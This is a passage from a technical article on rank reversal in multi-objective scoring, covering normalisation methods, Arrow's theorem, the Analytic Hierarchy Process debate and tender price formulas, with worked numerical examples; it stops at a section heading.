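# Option-set dependence and rank reversal when AI systems aggregate multiple objectives

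## How competing objectives are put on one scale, and why the other options can then matter

Rank reversal is a change in the order of two options when neither option has changed. It can occur when a system rates options on several objectives and combines each option's ratings into one total. Many common ways of combining ratings depend on the whole option set, meaning all the options the system scores together in one decision. Adding or removing a third option can then move B above A, even if nobody would ever choose the third option.

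Decision analysts, who call the objectives "criteria", have argued about rank reversal since the early 1980s, when it turned up in one popular method. Wang and Luo's *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) describes it in several others, including the plain weighted sum and the counting of ranks. AI systems that pursue more than one objective now use the same arithmetic. The options may be the actions open to a learning agent, the answers that a language model produces during training, or the models on a leaderboard.

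### Why raw scores need a common scale

Suppose a planning system must choose one of three routes for a delivery vehicle. It scores each route for speed, in kilometres per hour, and for safety, in points from an inspector. Higher is better on both. Each objective has a weight, which is a number that sets how much it counts in the total, and here the two weights are equal. Route A scores 90 for speed and 60 for safety, route B scores 60 and 80, and route C scores 10 and 40.

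Adding the raw scores gives A 150 and B 140. Measuring speed in miles per hour instead gives A 55.9 + 60 = 115.9 and B 37.3 + 80 = 117.3, so the change of unit alone puts B ahead. A sum of raw scores always contains an exchange rate that nobody chose, in this case one point of safety for one unit of speed.

Competing objectives are usually put on one scale by normalisation, which rescales each objective's scores so that they can sensibly be added to those of the others. Domínguez-Torreiro (2023), in *Step 4 Normalisation*, a training lecture at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives two further reasons to normalise. First, scores in the same unit may still differ greatly in spread, as GDP per head and research funding per head do when both are in euros, and the objective with the larger spread would then dominate the total. Second, a high score may be good on one objective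 and bad on another, as with employment and unemployment rates.

Most of what follows uses four normalisations. Here x is an option's score on one objective, and statistics such as the highest score, lowest score and mean are calculated over the current option set.

- Range normalisation, or min-max: (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest). The best option on the objective gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
- Standard-deviation normalisation, or the z-score: (x − mean) / standard deviation. The rescaled scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
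- Division by the maximum or by the sum: x / highest, or x / (sum of all scores). The best option gets 1, or else the scores become shares that add up to 1.
- Average win rate: on each objective, the number of other options that the option beats, divided by the number of other options. The average over the objectives is the option's total. A tie usually counts as half a win.

With the first three, the analyst multiplies each rescaled score by its objective's weight and adds the products. For objectives where less is better, range normalisation uses (highest − x) / (highest − lowest). *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025), a textbook chapter that presents the weighted sum with division by the maximum, uses lowest / x for such objectives.

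Each of these formulas includes a quantity that depends on the whole option set, such as the highest score, the mean, or the number of rivals, so an option's score can change when the other options change.

### The worked example under range normalisation

Among A, B and C, speeds run from 10 to 90, a range of 80, and safety from 40 to 80, a range of 40. B comes out ahead, 1.625 to 1.500. A fourth route, D, scores (5, 0). It is slower and less safe than each of the other three, so it is a dominated option, meaning that some other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Adding D increases the speed range to 85 and the safety range to 80.

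| Route | Speed, safety | Speed + safety, normalised without D | Speed + safety, normalised with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 60 | 1.000 + 0.500 = 1.500 | 1.000 + 0.750 = 1.750 |
| B | 60, 80 | 0.625 + 1.000 = 1.625 | 0.647 + 1.000 = 1.647 |
| C | 10, 40 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.059 + 0.500 = 0.559 |
| D | 5, 0 | | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A now leads. D comes last with a total of zero, and a planner who saw only the winner would have no reason to suspect that D affected the result.

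To find the cause, subtract B's total from A's. The lowest scores cancel, because the formula subtracts the same number from both routes. Writing w1 and w2 for the weights of speed and safety, and R1 and R2 for their ranges, what remains is

gap = w1 · 30/R1 − w2 · 20/R2.

A is 30 km/h faster than B, and B is 20 points safer than A, whether or not D is included. But adding D widens the speed range (R1) from 80 to 85 km/h and the safety range (R2) from 40 to 80 points. When each difference is divided by its range and the two objectives are weighted equally, A's lead over B changes from 30/80 − 20/40 = −0.125 without D to 30/85 − 20/80 = +0.103 with D, so the ranking reverses. With equal weights, A leads whenever R2 is more than two thirds of R1, and adding D raises that ratio from 0.50 to 0.94.

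A new option can put A ahead without being as bad as D. A route scoring (10, 26), which C dominates, stretches the safety range to 54, which is enough to give A a slight lead. A route scoring (5, 40) instead stretches only the speed range, which increases B's lead to 0.147. Whether a bad option helps A or B therefore depends on which range it stretches, and by how much relative to the other.

The comparison between two options therefore depends on each objective's effective weight, which is its stated weight divided by its range. The stated weights here are equal with or without D, but the effective weights change. Without D they are 1/80 for speed and 1/40 for safety, so one point of safety counts as much as 2 km/h. With D they are 1/85 and 1/80, so a point of safety counts as much as 1.06 km/h. B gives up 30 km/h for 20 points of safety, or 1.5 km/h per point, so this trade raises its score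 without D and lowers it with D.

The choice of normalisation method can greatly change how much one objective counts against another. Domínguez-Torreiro's lecture gives an example with 27 countries, where employment rates range from 64.8 to 82.9 per cent and long-term unemployment rates from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent. Under equal stated weights and range normalisation, one percentage point of long-term unemployment offsets 18.1/7.2, or about 2.5, points of employment. Dividing by the standard deviation instead makes it about 3.1 points, and dividing by the highest value makes it about 10.8. The 7.7 per cent is Greece's rate, so the exchange rate used to compare any two other countries depends partly on Greece's data.

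Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024), in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, studied the same mechanism by changing only the minimum and maximum of each scale in two published country indices. The data and stated weights stayed the same, but the rankings changed markedly. They call the choice of scale ends an implicit reweighting, in which criteria with small ranges get too much weight. It is therefore a mistake to set the weights first and the scale afterwards, as if these were separate steps, because a weight has no definite meaning until the scale is set.

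In *PEJWAK*, a paper on a new scoring rule for decisions with several criteria, Edalatpanah (2026) proves the general result behind the example. When the option set changes, range normalisation multiplies every gap between options on an objective by the old range divided by the new one. This factor is always positive, so no two options change order on a single objective. But the factor differs between objectives (0.94 for speed and 0.50 for safety when D is added), so the overall order can reverse when the gaps are combined.

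This kind of reversal requires an end of a scale to move, but such a move does not always cause one. Edalatpanah took eight invented suppliers with scores on five criteria, deleted each in turn, and in a separate trial added a ninth that was worse than all eight on every criterion. Adding the ninth reversed the order of three pairs. Every deletion moved at least one end of a scale, but five of the eight reversed nothing and the other three reversed two pairs each. One synthetic table cannot show how often such reversals occur in general, and the paper's scoring rule is more elaborate than a weighted sum, although a supplier's score depends on the other suppliers only through the normalisation.

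One of those deletions is easy to check with a plain weighted sum. Supplier 5 finished well above several other bidders but had by far the lowest score, 22, on the least important criterion, which had a weight of 0.10. Without supplier 5, the lowest score is supplier 1's 56, so supplier 1's normalised score on that criterion drops from 0.459 to 0. Its weighted sum falls from 0.640 to 0.594, while supplier 7's falls from 0.619 to 0.601, which puts supplier 7 ahead.

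### Average win rates react to different options

Range normalisation preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between options, on a scale set by the extreme scores, whereas the average win rate records only which option beats which. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average win rate ranks options exactly as the Borda count does, an eighteenth-century voting method that gives candidates points for their position in each voter's ranking.

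Among routes A, B and C, A beats both others on speed and one of the two on safety, for an average score of 0.75. B beats one on speed and both on safety, so it also scores 0.75. When D is added, A and B each beat it on both objectives, so they still tie, now at 5/6.

If we replace D with a route E that scores (70, 50), range normalisation still gives A 1.500 and B 1.625, because E lies inside both existing ranges. A dominates E, but adding E changes the win rates. On speed, E falls between A and B, so A beats all three other routes and B beats only one. On safety, E is below both. A's average win rate is now 0.833 and B's is 0.667.

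Let k1 be the number of options that fall between A and B on speed, and k2 the number that fall between them on safety. With n options in the set and no ties, A's lead in average win rate is (k1 − k2) / (2(n − 1)). An option that is worse than both on speed and safety adds to neither count, however bad it is. An option between them on either objective adds one to that objective's count, however close it is to A or B, so the win rate measures the distance between two options by the number of others between them.

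The table shows A's lead over B under each normalisation. A negative number means that B leads.

| Normalisation | A, B, C | With D = (5, 0) | With E = (70, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | −0.125 | +0.103 | −0.125 |
| Standard deviation | −0.316 | +0.171 | −0.334 |
| Division by the maximum | +0.083 | +0.083 | +0.083 |
| Division by the sum | +0.076 | +0.071 | +0.043 |
| Average win rate | 0 | 0 | +0.167 |

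The rows use different scales, so the signs of the numbers can be compared across rows, but their sizes mostly cannot. Even when A, B and C are the only options, the methods disagree about which route is best. This disagreement is distinct from rank reversal but has the same cause. Each method divides by a different quantity and so implies a different exchange rate between speed and safety.

Standard-deviation normalisation reverses the order when D is added, for the same reason as range normalisation. Unlike the range, the standard deviation changes at least a little with nearly every new option, even one like E that sits well inside the existing scores.

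Under division by the maximum, adding a dominated option cannot change the ranking, as the table suggests, because such an option cannot exceed the highest score on any objective. Adding a non-dominated option can. For example, adding a very fast and very unsafe route that scores (150, 0) raises the speed divisor from 90 to 150. A's lead of 0.083 then becomes a deficit of 0.050, even though the new route finishes behind both original routes.

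The number of options also matters when scores are divided by their sum. Adding two routes that A dominates, each scoring 85 on speed and 0 on safety, raises the speed total from 160 to 330 and leaves the safety total at 180. This puts B ahead by 0.020, though adding only one of these routes would not have put it ahead.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the kinds of rank reversal

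Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the order of two options depend only on those two options. "Irrelevant" is a technical term for every option outside the pair, including serious contenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) reports the political scientist Gerry Mackie's complaint that, under IIA, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader must not affect the social ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 election, even though Nader was on the ballot.

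Some researchers define "rank reversal" more broadly than others. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) counts any change in ranking after a modification that should make no difference, including a change to the comparison scale or the weighting procedure. Those are changes of method, so a different ranking is less surprising. In the harder cases, the method and the two options being compared stay the same, but something else in the option set changes. There are four ways to make such a change, each of which tests the method differently, and a method can pass one test and fail another.

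Adding or removing an option is the case of D and E, and of the deleted supplier.

Copying an option means adding an exact or near duplicate of it. An exact copy doesn't change the range of scores, so it doesn't affect range normalisation, but it can affect division by the sum. A near-copy can change win rates in favour of the option it resembles. For example, adding a route that scores (59, 79), slightly worse than B on both objectives, turns the tie into a lead for B of 0.833 to 0.667, because B beats the new route on both objectives and A beats it only on speed. Anyone who wants B to win therefore has an incentive to enter a slightly worse version of it.

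If C's safety score falls from 40 to 20, the number of options stays the same, but the safety range grows from 40 to 60. Under range normalisation, A then leads B by 0.042 because C, the route that was already last, has become worse.

Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, give an example of this kind from control engineering, where an automated system divides a scarce resource such as grid capacity among several users. The scores are costs to two users, so lower is better. The rule divides each user's cost by the range of that user's costs across the outcomes, then adds the results. Outcome x costs the users (2, 4), y costs them (4, 2) and z costs them (3, 3). Both ranges are 2, so x and y tie at 3. If only z changes, to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6. Then x scores 2/3 + 4/6 = 4/3 and y scores 4/3 + 2/6 = 5/3, so x ranks above y. They worry that a user or the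 designer could manipulate the order of x and y by altering the reported cost of another outcome.

Splitting the problem into pairs means running the method on two options at a time and comparing the results with the full ranking. With only two options, range normalisation gives the better one 1 and the worse one 0 on each objective, whatever the margin, so an option's total is the sum of the weights of the objectives on which it wins. A and B therefore tie under equal weights. If speed has a weight of 0.55 and safety 0.45, A beats B by 0.55 to 0.45 when only those two are compared, but B beats A by 0.794 to 0.775 when C is included again.

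With three equally weighted objectives, the pairwise version is majority voting among the objectives, and majorities can form a cycle. If one objective ranks the options x, y, z, another y, z, x, and another z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one. Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. So comparing the options in pairs may produce no ranking, even though it at first seems an obvious way to stop the other options from mattering.

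### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble is not confined to particular voting methods. His setting has a group of people, each with a ranking of the same three or more options, and a procedure that turns their rankings into a collective one. In plain words, he proved that no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of individual rankings;
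- always return a ranking, possibly with ties but never a circle;
- put x above y whenever everybody does;
- avoid a dictator, a person whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference;
- satisfy IIA.

The theorem also applies to a single decision-maker with several objectives if each objective is treated as a voter. Pairwise majority voting satisfies IIA but can fail to produce a ranking. The Borda count, and therefore the average win rate, always produces a ranking but violates IIA. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with three voters and four candidates, one candidate leads another by 11 points to 10. A voter who already preferred the runner-up then moves the leader from second place to last. The leader falls to 9 points and loses, even though no voter has changed their preference between the two.

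Arrow's version of IIA keeps the option set fixed and varies what people think of the options, so strictly speaking it covers cases like worsening C, not adding D. But Arrow motivated the condition with a candidate who dies after the poll, which removes an option, and some later writers think he confused two requirements. The difference matters little in practice for a formula that recomputes its scale each time, because worsening C and adding D both stretch the same range.

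One reason to doubt that the theorem applies to a system that adds up objectives is that it requires the procedure to accept any combination of rankings. People can change their minds, but a criterion can rank given options in only one way, as the philosopher Susan Hurley argued about moral values. However, related theorems cover a single fixed set of rankings, though they replace IIA with a condition that makes the procedure treat all pairs with the same pattern of rankings alike. Gordienko and colleagues make the more practical point that objectives often have some structure. If the options can be placed along a line so that each objective ranks one point highest and ranks options lower the further they lie from it, majority voting among an odd number of objectives yields a proper ranking and satisfies IIA. One has to check whether a given set of objectives has that structure.

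The larger reservation is that Arrow's theorem covers procedures that use only orderings. Such a procedure uses the fact that route A is faster than route B, but not that the difference is 30 km/h. Arrow left out strengths of preference on purpose, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Range normalisation and related methods use the size of the difference, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

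The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to numerical utilities and found that the impossibility remains unless the numbers are comparable between people. Hall and colleagues state the result for costs. Suppose differences on each scale are meaningful, but its unit and zero point are arbitrary and have no known relation to those of the other scales. Then, with at least three options, the only rules that respect unanimity, satisfy IIA and do not jump when the scores change slightly are dictatorial. Once one unit on one scale equals a known number of units on another, weighted sums satisfy all these requirements.

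The reversal of A and B reflects the properties of range normalisation, not just the particular scores. Range normalisation was chosen because it gives the same totals whether speed is measured in kilometres or miles per hour. It also respects unanimity, and neither speed nor safety is a dictator. Any rule with these properties must violate IIA for some sets of scores. Because no exchange rate between speed and safety is given, range normalisation derives one from the option set, and that rate can change when the options change.

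If someone can say how many kilometres per hour a point of safety is worth, that number and the raw scores are enough to rank routes A and B, and no third route can affect their order. Fixed bounds, which are scale ends set in advance rather than recomputed from the current options, have the same effect, but whoever sets them is also choosing the exchange rate, knowingly or not. Some multiplicative rules need no common unit. The one that Hall and colleagues describe multiplies together the users' improvements over a fixed worst case. It satisfies only a weaker form of IIA, in which the order of two outcomes may also depend on that worst case.

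## A copied option in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

Rank reversal first drew attention in the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty of the University of Pittsburgh set out in a 1980 book. AHP remains one of the most widely used methods for decisions with several criteria, partly because the decision-maker only has to compare items two at a time, without measuring anything.

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), as Kang and Stam (1994) describe it in *PAHAP*, the decision-maker compares every pair of options on each criterion and states how many times better one is than the other, from 1 (equally good) to 9. AHP turns these judgments into priorities, which are positive numbers that sum to 1 under each criterion. The decision-maker compares the criteria in the same way to get their weights. An option's total is the weighted sum of its priorities.

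Suppose B is judged nine times as good as both A and C, and A and C are judged equally good. These judgments are consistent with each other, so A, B and C score 1, 9 and 1, and dividing by the sum gives priorities of 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Real judgments are rarely this consistent. Saaty reconciles them by taking the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons, which is the set of priorities that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. The original AHP divides by the sum in both cases, so adding an option changes the divisor for every criterion.

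### Belton and Gear's example

In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example in which adding an exact copy of the winning option makes that option lose. Barzilai and Golany (1991) reprint the example in full in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*. It has three equally weighted criteria, and option D is a copy of B, the original winner.

| | A | B | C | D | Sum without D | Sum with D |
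|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First criterion | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Second criterion | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Third criterion | 8 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Total without D | 0.451 | 0.470 | 0.079 | | | |
| Total with D | 0.365 | 0.289 | 0.057 | 0.289 | | |

A's total without D, for example, is (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18) / 3 = 0.451. To see why D matters, write S1, S2 and S3 for the three sums. A's lead over B is then one third of

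8/S2 − 8/S1 − 1/S3.

Without D, the first two sums are equal, so A's eight-point advantage on the second criterion cancels B's on the first. B wins because it scores one point higher on the third. D adds 9 to the first sum and 1 to the second. Dividing by the new sums gives B an advantage of 8/20 = 0.40 on the first criterion and A an advantage of 8/12 = 0.67 on the second.

Copying A instead would have increased B's lead from 0.019 to 0.102. Copying an option hurts it here because the copy adds most to the sums of the criteria on which that option is strong. With average win rates, by contrast, a near-copy of route B helped B.

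Some authors have tried to set the example aside, for instance by suggesting that duplicates and near-duplicates be removed before the analysis, but rank reversal can occur without them. Kang and Stam reprint an example from Dyer's *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1990) with four equally weighted criteria. Options P (1, 9, 1, 3), Q (9, 1, 9, 1) and R (8, 1, 4, 5) get totals of 0.320, 0.336 and 0.344. Adding S (4, 1, 8, 5), which is not a close copy of any of them, moves P from last to first, with totals of 0.264 for P, 0.243 for Q, and 0.246 for both R and S.

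Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*, object that a ratio of 9 to 8 cannot come from Saaty's scale, which allows only whole numbers and their reciprocals. The third criterion does use that ratio, but the ranking can still reverse when every judgment is permitted. In one of their own recalculations with permitted judgments, B leads A by 0.464 to 0.457, and adding a near-copy of B puts A ahead by 0.373 to 0.290.

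In *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, Kazibudzki (2022) argues from simulations that priorities are only estimates, so examples that treat them as exact prove nothing. Uncertain judgments are a good reason to distrust a lead of 0.470 to 0.451, but they do not explain the reversal, because the arithmetic produces it even when every judgment is exactly right.

### Dividing by the maximum

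Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the highest score on that criterion instead of by the sum of the scores. In their example, the highest score on each of the three criteria is 9. B then leads A by 2.11 to 2.00 (before averaging over the criteria), and adding copies of an option doesn't change these totals.

As with the delivery routes, an option that raises a maximum can still reverse the order. Suppose an option E scores (11, 1, 1). The 11 is slightly outside Saaty's range, but it simplifies the arithmetic. The maximum on the first criterion rises to 11, and A now leads B by 1.98 to 1.93. E comes third, with 1.22.

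Saaty and Luis Vargas published a counterexample to division by the maximum in 1984. Peng and colleagues reprint an example from Belton and Gear's 1985 reply that shows the same weakness. A scores (0.20, 0.35, 0.30) and B scores (0.40, 0.30, 0.10), so after each score is divided by the maximum for its criterion, A leads by 2.50 to 2.19. Option C is then added with scores of (0.40, 0.35, 0.60), which equal the best score on two criteria and double it on the third. Dividing by the new maximum halves A's and B's normalized scores on the third criterion, and B now leads A by 2.02 to 2.00. C ranks first, so the reversal matters only if C later drops out or the decision-maker needs a second choice.

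Saaty eventually kept both divisors. The "distributive mode" of AHP divides by the sum and the "ideal mode" divides by the maximum. Kang and Stam wrote that rankings remain the same in ideal mode, and the AHP software of the time came with the same promise. But *Rank, Normalization and Idealization in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 2003) gives an example in which adding an option changes the winner. The two criteria, efficiency and cost, have equal weights, and higher scores are better on both. A scores 3 for efficiency and 1 for cost, while B scores 1 and 2. Ideal mode gives A 0.750 and B 0.667. Adding C, which scores 6 and 0.25, gives B 0.583, C 0.563 and A 0.500.

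Saaty's remedy is to compute the maxima once, from the original options, and keep them. C's efficiency then counts as 2 instead of 1, and the totals are C 1.063, A 0.750 and B 0.667. A stays ahead of B, as it would with any other fixed bounds. But the original options now permanently set the exchange rate between efficiency and cost. If A and C had been the original options and B had come later, the same calculation would give B 1.083, A 0.750 and C 0.625. With the same options and judgments, B would win instead of C because the options arrived in a different order.

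### Whether a copy should matter

Saaty and Vargas also argued that some reversals are legitimate. Saaty defended this in his 2003 paper with an example that uses Belton and Gear's numbers. A factory has three divisions, each able to produce 33,333 tons. Each division splits its capacity among the products in proportion to the scores in the table above. Without D, the factory makes 46,970 tons of B and 45,117 of A. Once it also makes D, it produces 36,547 tons of A and 28,888 each of B and D. The reversal is reasonable here because D uses capacity that B had before.

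The factory example shows that dividing by the sum can be the right way to share out a fixed amount, but choosing one option is a different problem. If D is a true copy of B, the factory now makes 57,776 tons of what is effectively one product, well above its output of A. The method ranks A first only because it counts that product as two.

Saaty's other example is closer to a choice. A woman prefers one of two hats, discovers that the shop has many copies of it, and buys the other. If they had been computers, she would have bought the one she preferred. Her judgments of the items are the same in both cases, so Saaty concludes that the decision-maker must say whether the number of copies matters. They should use distributive mode if it does and ideal mode if it doesn't.

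This is a reasonable account of hats, but it does little to justify the size of the penalty AHP imposes. The penalty depends on the column sums, and AHP has no measure of how much the buyer cares about being different. Kang and Stam describe two job applicants with equal computer skills. AHP divides the priority for computer skills between them, although neither is less useful because the other exists. Kang and Stam accept rank reversal when a criterion is scarce, as factory capacity is, but object that the original AHP makes the same adjustment whether or not it is.

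### What a weight refers to

Dyer argued that AHP rankings are "arbitrary", even without copied options, because the method lets people set the criteria weights without reference to the options' scores. Saaty replied that a method is not arbitrary just because it does not follow the axioms of utility theory. But Dyer's objection depends on the link between a criterion's weight and its scale, as in range normalisation, not on those axioms.

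Bertram Schoner and William Wedley proposed in 1989 to make the weights depend on the normalisation. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, explain the idea through units. When priorities sum to 1, the unit is the total amount of the criterion that all the options supply, and the weight is the value of that total. A new option increases the total, so if the weight stays the same, each point of the original score loses value, and it loses more on some criteria than on others.

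The correction is to multiply each weight by the new sum divided by the old one, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. In Belton and Gear's example, the three factors are 20/11, 12/11 and 27/18, and the weights change from one third each to 0.412, 0.247 and 0.340. B then scores 0.320 to A's 0.307, a ratio of 1.041, which is the same as before the copy was added.

Such a correction can change the winner as well as the order of the other options. Wedley and Wijnmalen start with two options, whose totals are 0.477 and 0.523, and add a third that is very strong on one criterion. With the old weights, the totals become 0.346, 0.321 and 0.333, so the first option wins. With the corrected weights, they become 0.283, 0.311 and 0.406, so the new option wins.

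They get the same order in two other ways. One is to keep the original priorities and let the total exceed 1, so that the new option scores 0.684 against 0.477 and 0.523 for the existing options. The other is to choose a reference option on each criterion, give it a score of 1, and have the weight represent the value of that performance. The comparison then stays the same as long as the reference option doesn't change.

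The same confusion about units can cause a reversal when a criterion is deleted. In Wedley and Wijnmalen's example, five detailed criteria sit under two broader ones, and the two original options tie on one detailed criterion that carries 0.33 of the overall weight. Deleting that criterion should not affect the ranking, but AHP then rescales the two remaining criteria in its group, raising the overall weight of each from 0.11 to 0.275. The options' totals change from 0.477 and 0.523 to 0.51 and 0.49, which reverses their order. Finan and Hurley discovered this effect in 2002. If the analyst calculates the overall weights before deleting the criterion, the order stays the same.

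In their 1985 reply, Belton and Gear applied the same principle to division by the maximum. When C doubles the highest score on the third criterion, the weight of that criterion must double too, which restores A's lead of 2.50 to 2.19. Peng and colleagues claim that this revision still allows rank reversal. They start with A alone and equal weights, add B and then C, and find B ahead of A by 67 to 63. Starting with B alone, they find A ahead by 28 to 18. But adding C doesn't change the ratio of A to B in either calculation. The rankings differ because the two calculations start from different value judgments. "Equal weights" means that A's performances on the three criteria are equally valuable in the first calculation, and that B's are in the second.

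Saaty accepted a link between weights and sums in one case, when all the criteria are in dollars. He sets each weight in proportion to the total dollars under that criterion, and proves that adding new options then leaves the ratio between old ones unchanged. The disagreement is therefore about criteria with no common unit. Saaty allows a decision-maker to call two such criteria equally important in general. Dyer and Wedley consider this judgment incomplete until the decision-maker says which amounts of the two are equally important. The worked examples support Dyer and Wedley, because without those amounts AHP takes the exchange rate between the criteria from whichever options are present.

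Kang and Stam note that correcting the weights makes the questions harder to answer, because people must compare the average or total value of the options on each criterion. They also say that decision-makers must reassess the weights whenever an option enters or leaves. Wedley and Wijnmalen's formula removes the need for this reassessment, provided that the original weights referred to the original totals.

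### Multiplying instead of adding

Barzilai and Golany concluded that no normalisation can prevent rank reversal. They argued that normalising a score means adjusting it to the size of the other scores, so for any normalisation some set of scores will expose that dependence. The result applies to scales that are recomputed from the current options while the weights stay fixed, so it does not cover frozen maxima or corrected weights.

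They prefer to work with ratios between options instead of normalised scores. They require the ratios to be the same whether an option is deleted before or after the criteria are combined, which rules out rank reversal by definition. They also require the combined ratios to be consistent with one another. Averaging the ratios fails this second test. In Belton and Gear's example, A is 1/9, 9 and 8/9 times as good as B on the three criteria, an average of 3.33. But B is 9, 1/9 and 9/8 times as good as A, an average of 3.41, so each option appears more than three times as good as the other.

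The weighted geometric mean passes both tests. It raises each ratio to the power of its criterion's weight and multiplies the results. B's advantage over A is (9 × 1/9 × 9/8)^(1/3) = 1.040, and no third option enters the calculation. In *Scale Sensitivity and Rank Preservation in a Multiplicative Variant*, Lootsma developed a version of AHP that uses this method and replaces Saaty's 1 to 9 scale with geometric scales.

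The table applies the main proposals to Belton and Gear's example. Each entry is B's total divided by A's, so A ranks above B when the entry is below 1.

| Method | A, B, C | With D, a copy of B | With E = (11, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the sum | 1.041 | 0.791 | 0.794 |
| Division by the maximum | 1.056 | 1.056 | 0.974 |
| Division by the original maximum | 1.056 | 1.056 | 1.056 |
| Division by the sum, with corrected weights | 1.041 | 1.041 | 1.041 |
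| Weighted geometric mean | 1.040 | 1.040 | 1.040 |

Saaty raised two objections to multiplication. The first is that it gives wrong answers in cases where the right answer is known. He takes three options that yield $1 and $3, $2 and $4, and $3 and $5 on two criteria, so the correct shares are 0.222, 0.333 and 0.444. He reports 0.207, 0.369 and 0.425 for the multiplicative method, but these figures are wrong because he evaluates 3^(2/3) as 1 and takes an unnecessary square root. The correct multiplicative shares are 0.220, 0.335 and 0.445, which are almost right. The objection is still sound in principle. Suppose one option yields $0.50 and $10 and another yields $5 and $5. The first is worth more, $10.50 against $10, but with weights set by Saaty's own rule, the geometric mean puts the second ahead by 5.00 to 4.48. Multiplication penalises uneven performance, whether or not the decision-maker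 wants that.

His other objection is that a priority of 0.2 contributes less under a criterion with weight 0.5 than under one with weight 0.3, because 0.2^0.5 is 0.45 and 0.2^0.3 is 0.62. This matters less than it seems, because a ranking depends on ratios between options, and a larger exponent increases the effect of a ratio. An option with half its rival's priority scores 81 per cent as much as the rival under a weight of 0.3 and 71 per cent as much under 0.5.

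Kang and Stam's method, PAHAP, combines the criteria separately for each pair of options before comparing all of them. On each criterion it calculates an option's share of the pair's combined score, then averages the shares using the weights. In Belton and Gear's example, B gets 0.510 and A gets 0.490, and B stays ahead when D is added. Kang and Stam also apply PAHAP to the efficiency and cost example, where it ranks A first. The original AHP ranks A above both B and C when it compares two options at a time, but ranks A last when all three are present.

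They prove that PAHAP is free of rank reversal if an option that beats another in their direct comparison also does better than it against every third option. This condition can fail when the options have direct scores, although they say it always holds in that case. For example, with three equally weighted criteria and options x (9, 3, 1), y (1, 9, 3) and z (3, 1, 9), y beats x by 0.533 to 0.467, z beats y by the same margin, and x beats z, a kind of cycle that is also a problem in majority voting. PAHAP ranks y above x when only those two are present, but ties all three when z is added.

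### Stronger judgments with the same options

An AHP ranking can also change even if the option set stays the same. In *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Jiří Mazurek and Luis Ángel Calvo examine a NASA manual for a planned space station near the Moon. Astronauts compared 20 features of the living quarters in pairs, marking the more important one or a tie. The manual converts each preference into a ratio of 2, although the astronauts never said that one feature was twice as important as another.

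Mazurek and Calvo recalculated the priorities of six features with other ratios. With a ratio of 2, trash removal ranks above a room table by 0.163 to 0.162. With a ratio of 6, the table ranks higher by 0.147 to 0.137. The order changes between 3 and 4, though no preference is reversed. This happens because the eigenvector can change the order when all the ratios grow together and the judgments are not perfectly consistent. Taking the geometric mean of each row of the comparison table avoids this, because raising every ratio to a power k raises every row's mean to the same power and leaves their order unchanged. In the NASA example, the geometric mean gives the two features equal priority at every ratio tested.

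Replacing the eigenvector with the geometric mean does not prevent the reversal caused by a copied option. Belton and Gear's judgments are perfectly consistent, so both procedures give the same priorities. The reversal comes later, from dividing the priorities by their sum and adding them across criteria. An analyst who wants protection from both effects has to use the geometric mean within each criterion and also deal with the normalisation across criteria.

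*Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices*, a follow-up by Calvo and Mazurek (2026), acknowledges that Genest and colleagues showed the eigenvector's sensitivity in 1993 and estimates how common it is. Calvo and Mazurek generated 5,000 random patterns of preferences and ties for each number of items, coded each preference as 2, and then tried every whole number from 3 to 9. The eigenvector ranking changed at least once in 5.0 per cent of the patterns with four items and 94.5 per cent of those with nine. The top item changed in 15.5 per cent of the nine-item patterns. Saaty's usual check for inconsistent judgments offered little protection, since the ranking also changed in 94.2 per cent of the nine-item patterns that passed it. These percentages probably overstate the risk in practice, because real judgments are less haphazard than random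 ones and the count includes any change between two items, even the breaking of a tie.

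## Public tenders in which a losing bid decides the winner

A public buyer that cares about both quality and price usually scores every bid on each and awards the contract to the bid with the highest weighted total. European Union rules require buyers to publish the criteria, weights and calculation method beforehand. This is the plain weighted sum again, but the options are now companies' bids, so the calculation can affect which company wins the contract.

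Quality points mostly come from assessors using a preset scale. Prices come in euros or kronor, so the buyer needs a formula to turn them into points. Relative scoring uses the other bids in that formula, whereas absolute scoring uses only the bid's own price and numbers that the buyer fixed before opening the bids. Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender*, collected 38 formulas from the literature and from purchasing practice, and 24 of them are relative. Four common ones give a bid the following share of the price points:

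- Lowest price divided by own price: lowest / own.
- Distance from the lowest price: 1 − (own − lowest) / lowest. A bid at twice the lowest price gets zero, and a dearer one gets a negative score.
- Distance from the highest price: (highest − own) / (highest − lowest), which is range normalisation.
- Distance measured against the average price: 1 − (own − lowest) / average.

### A published example

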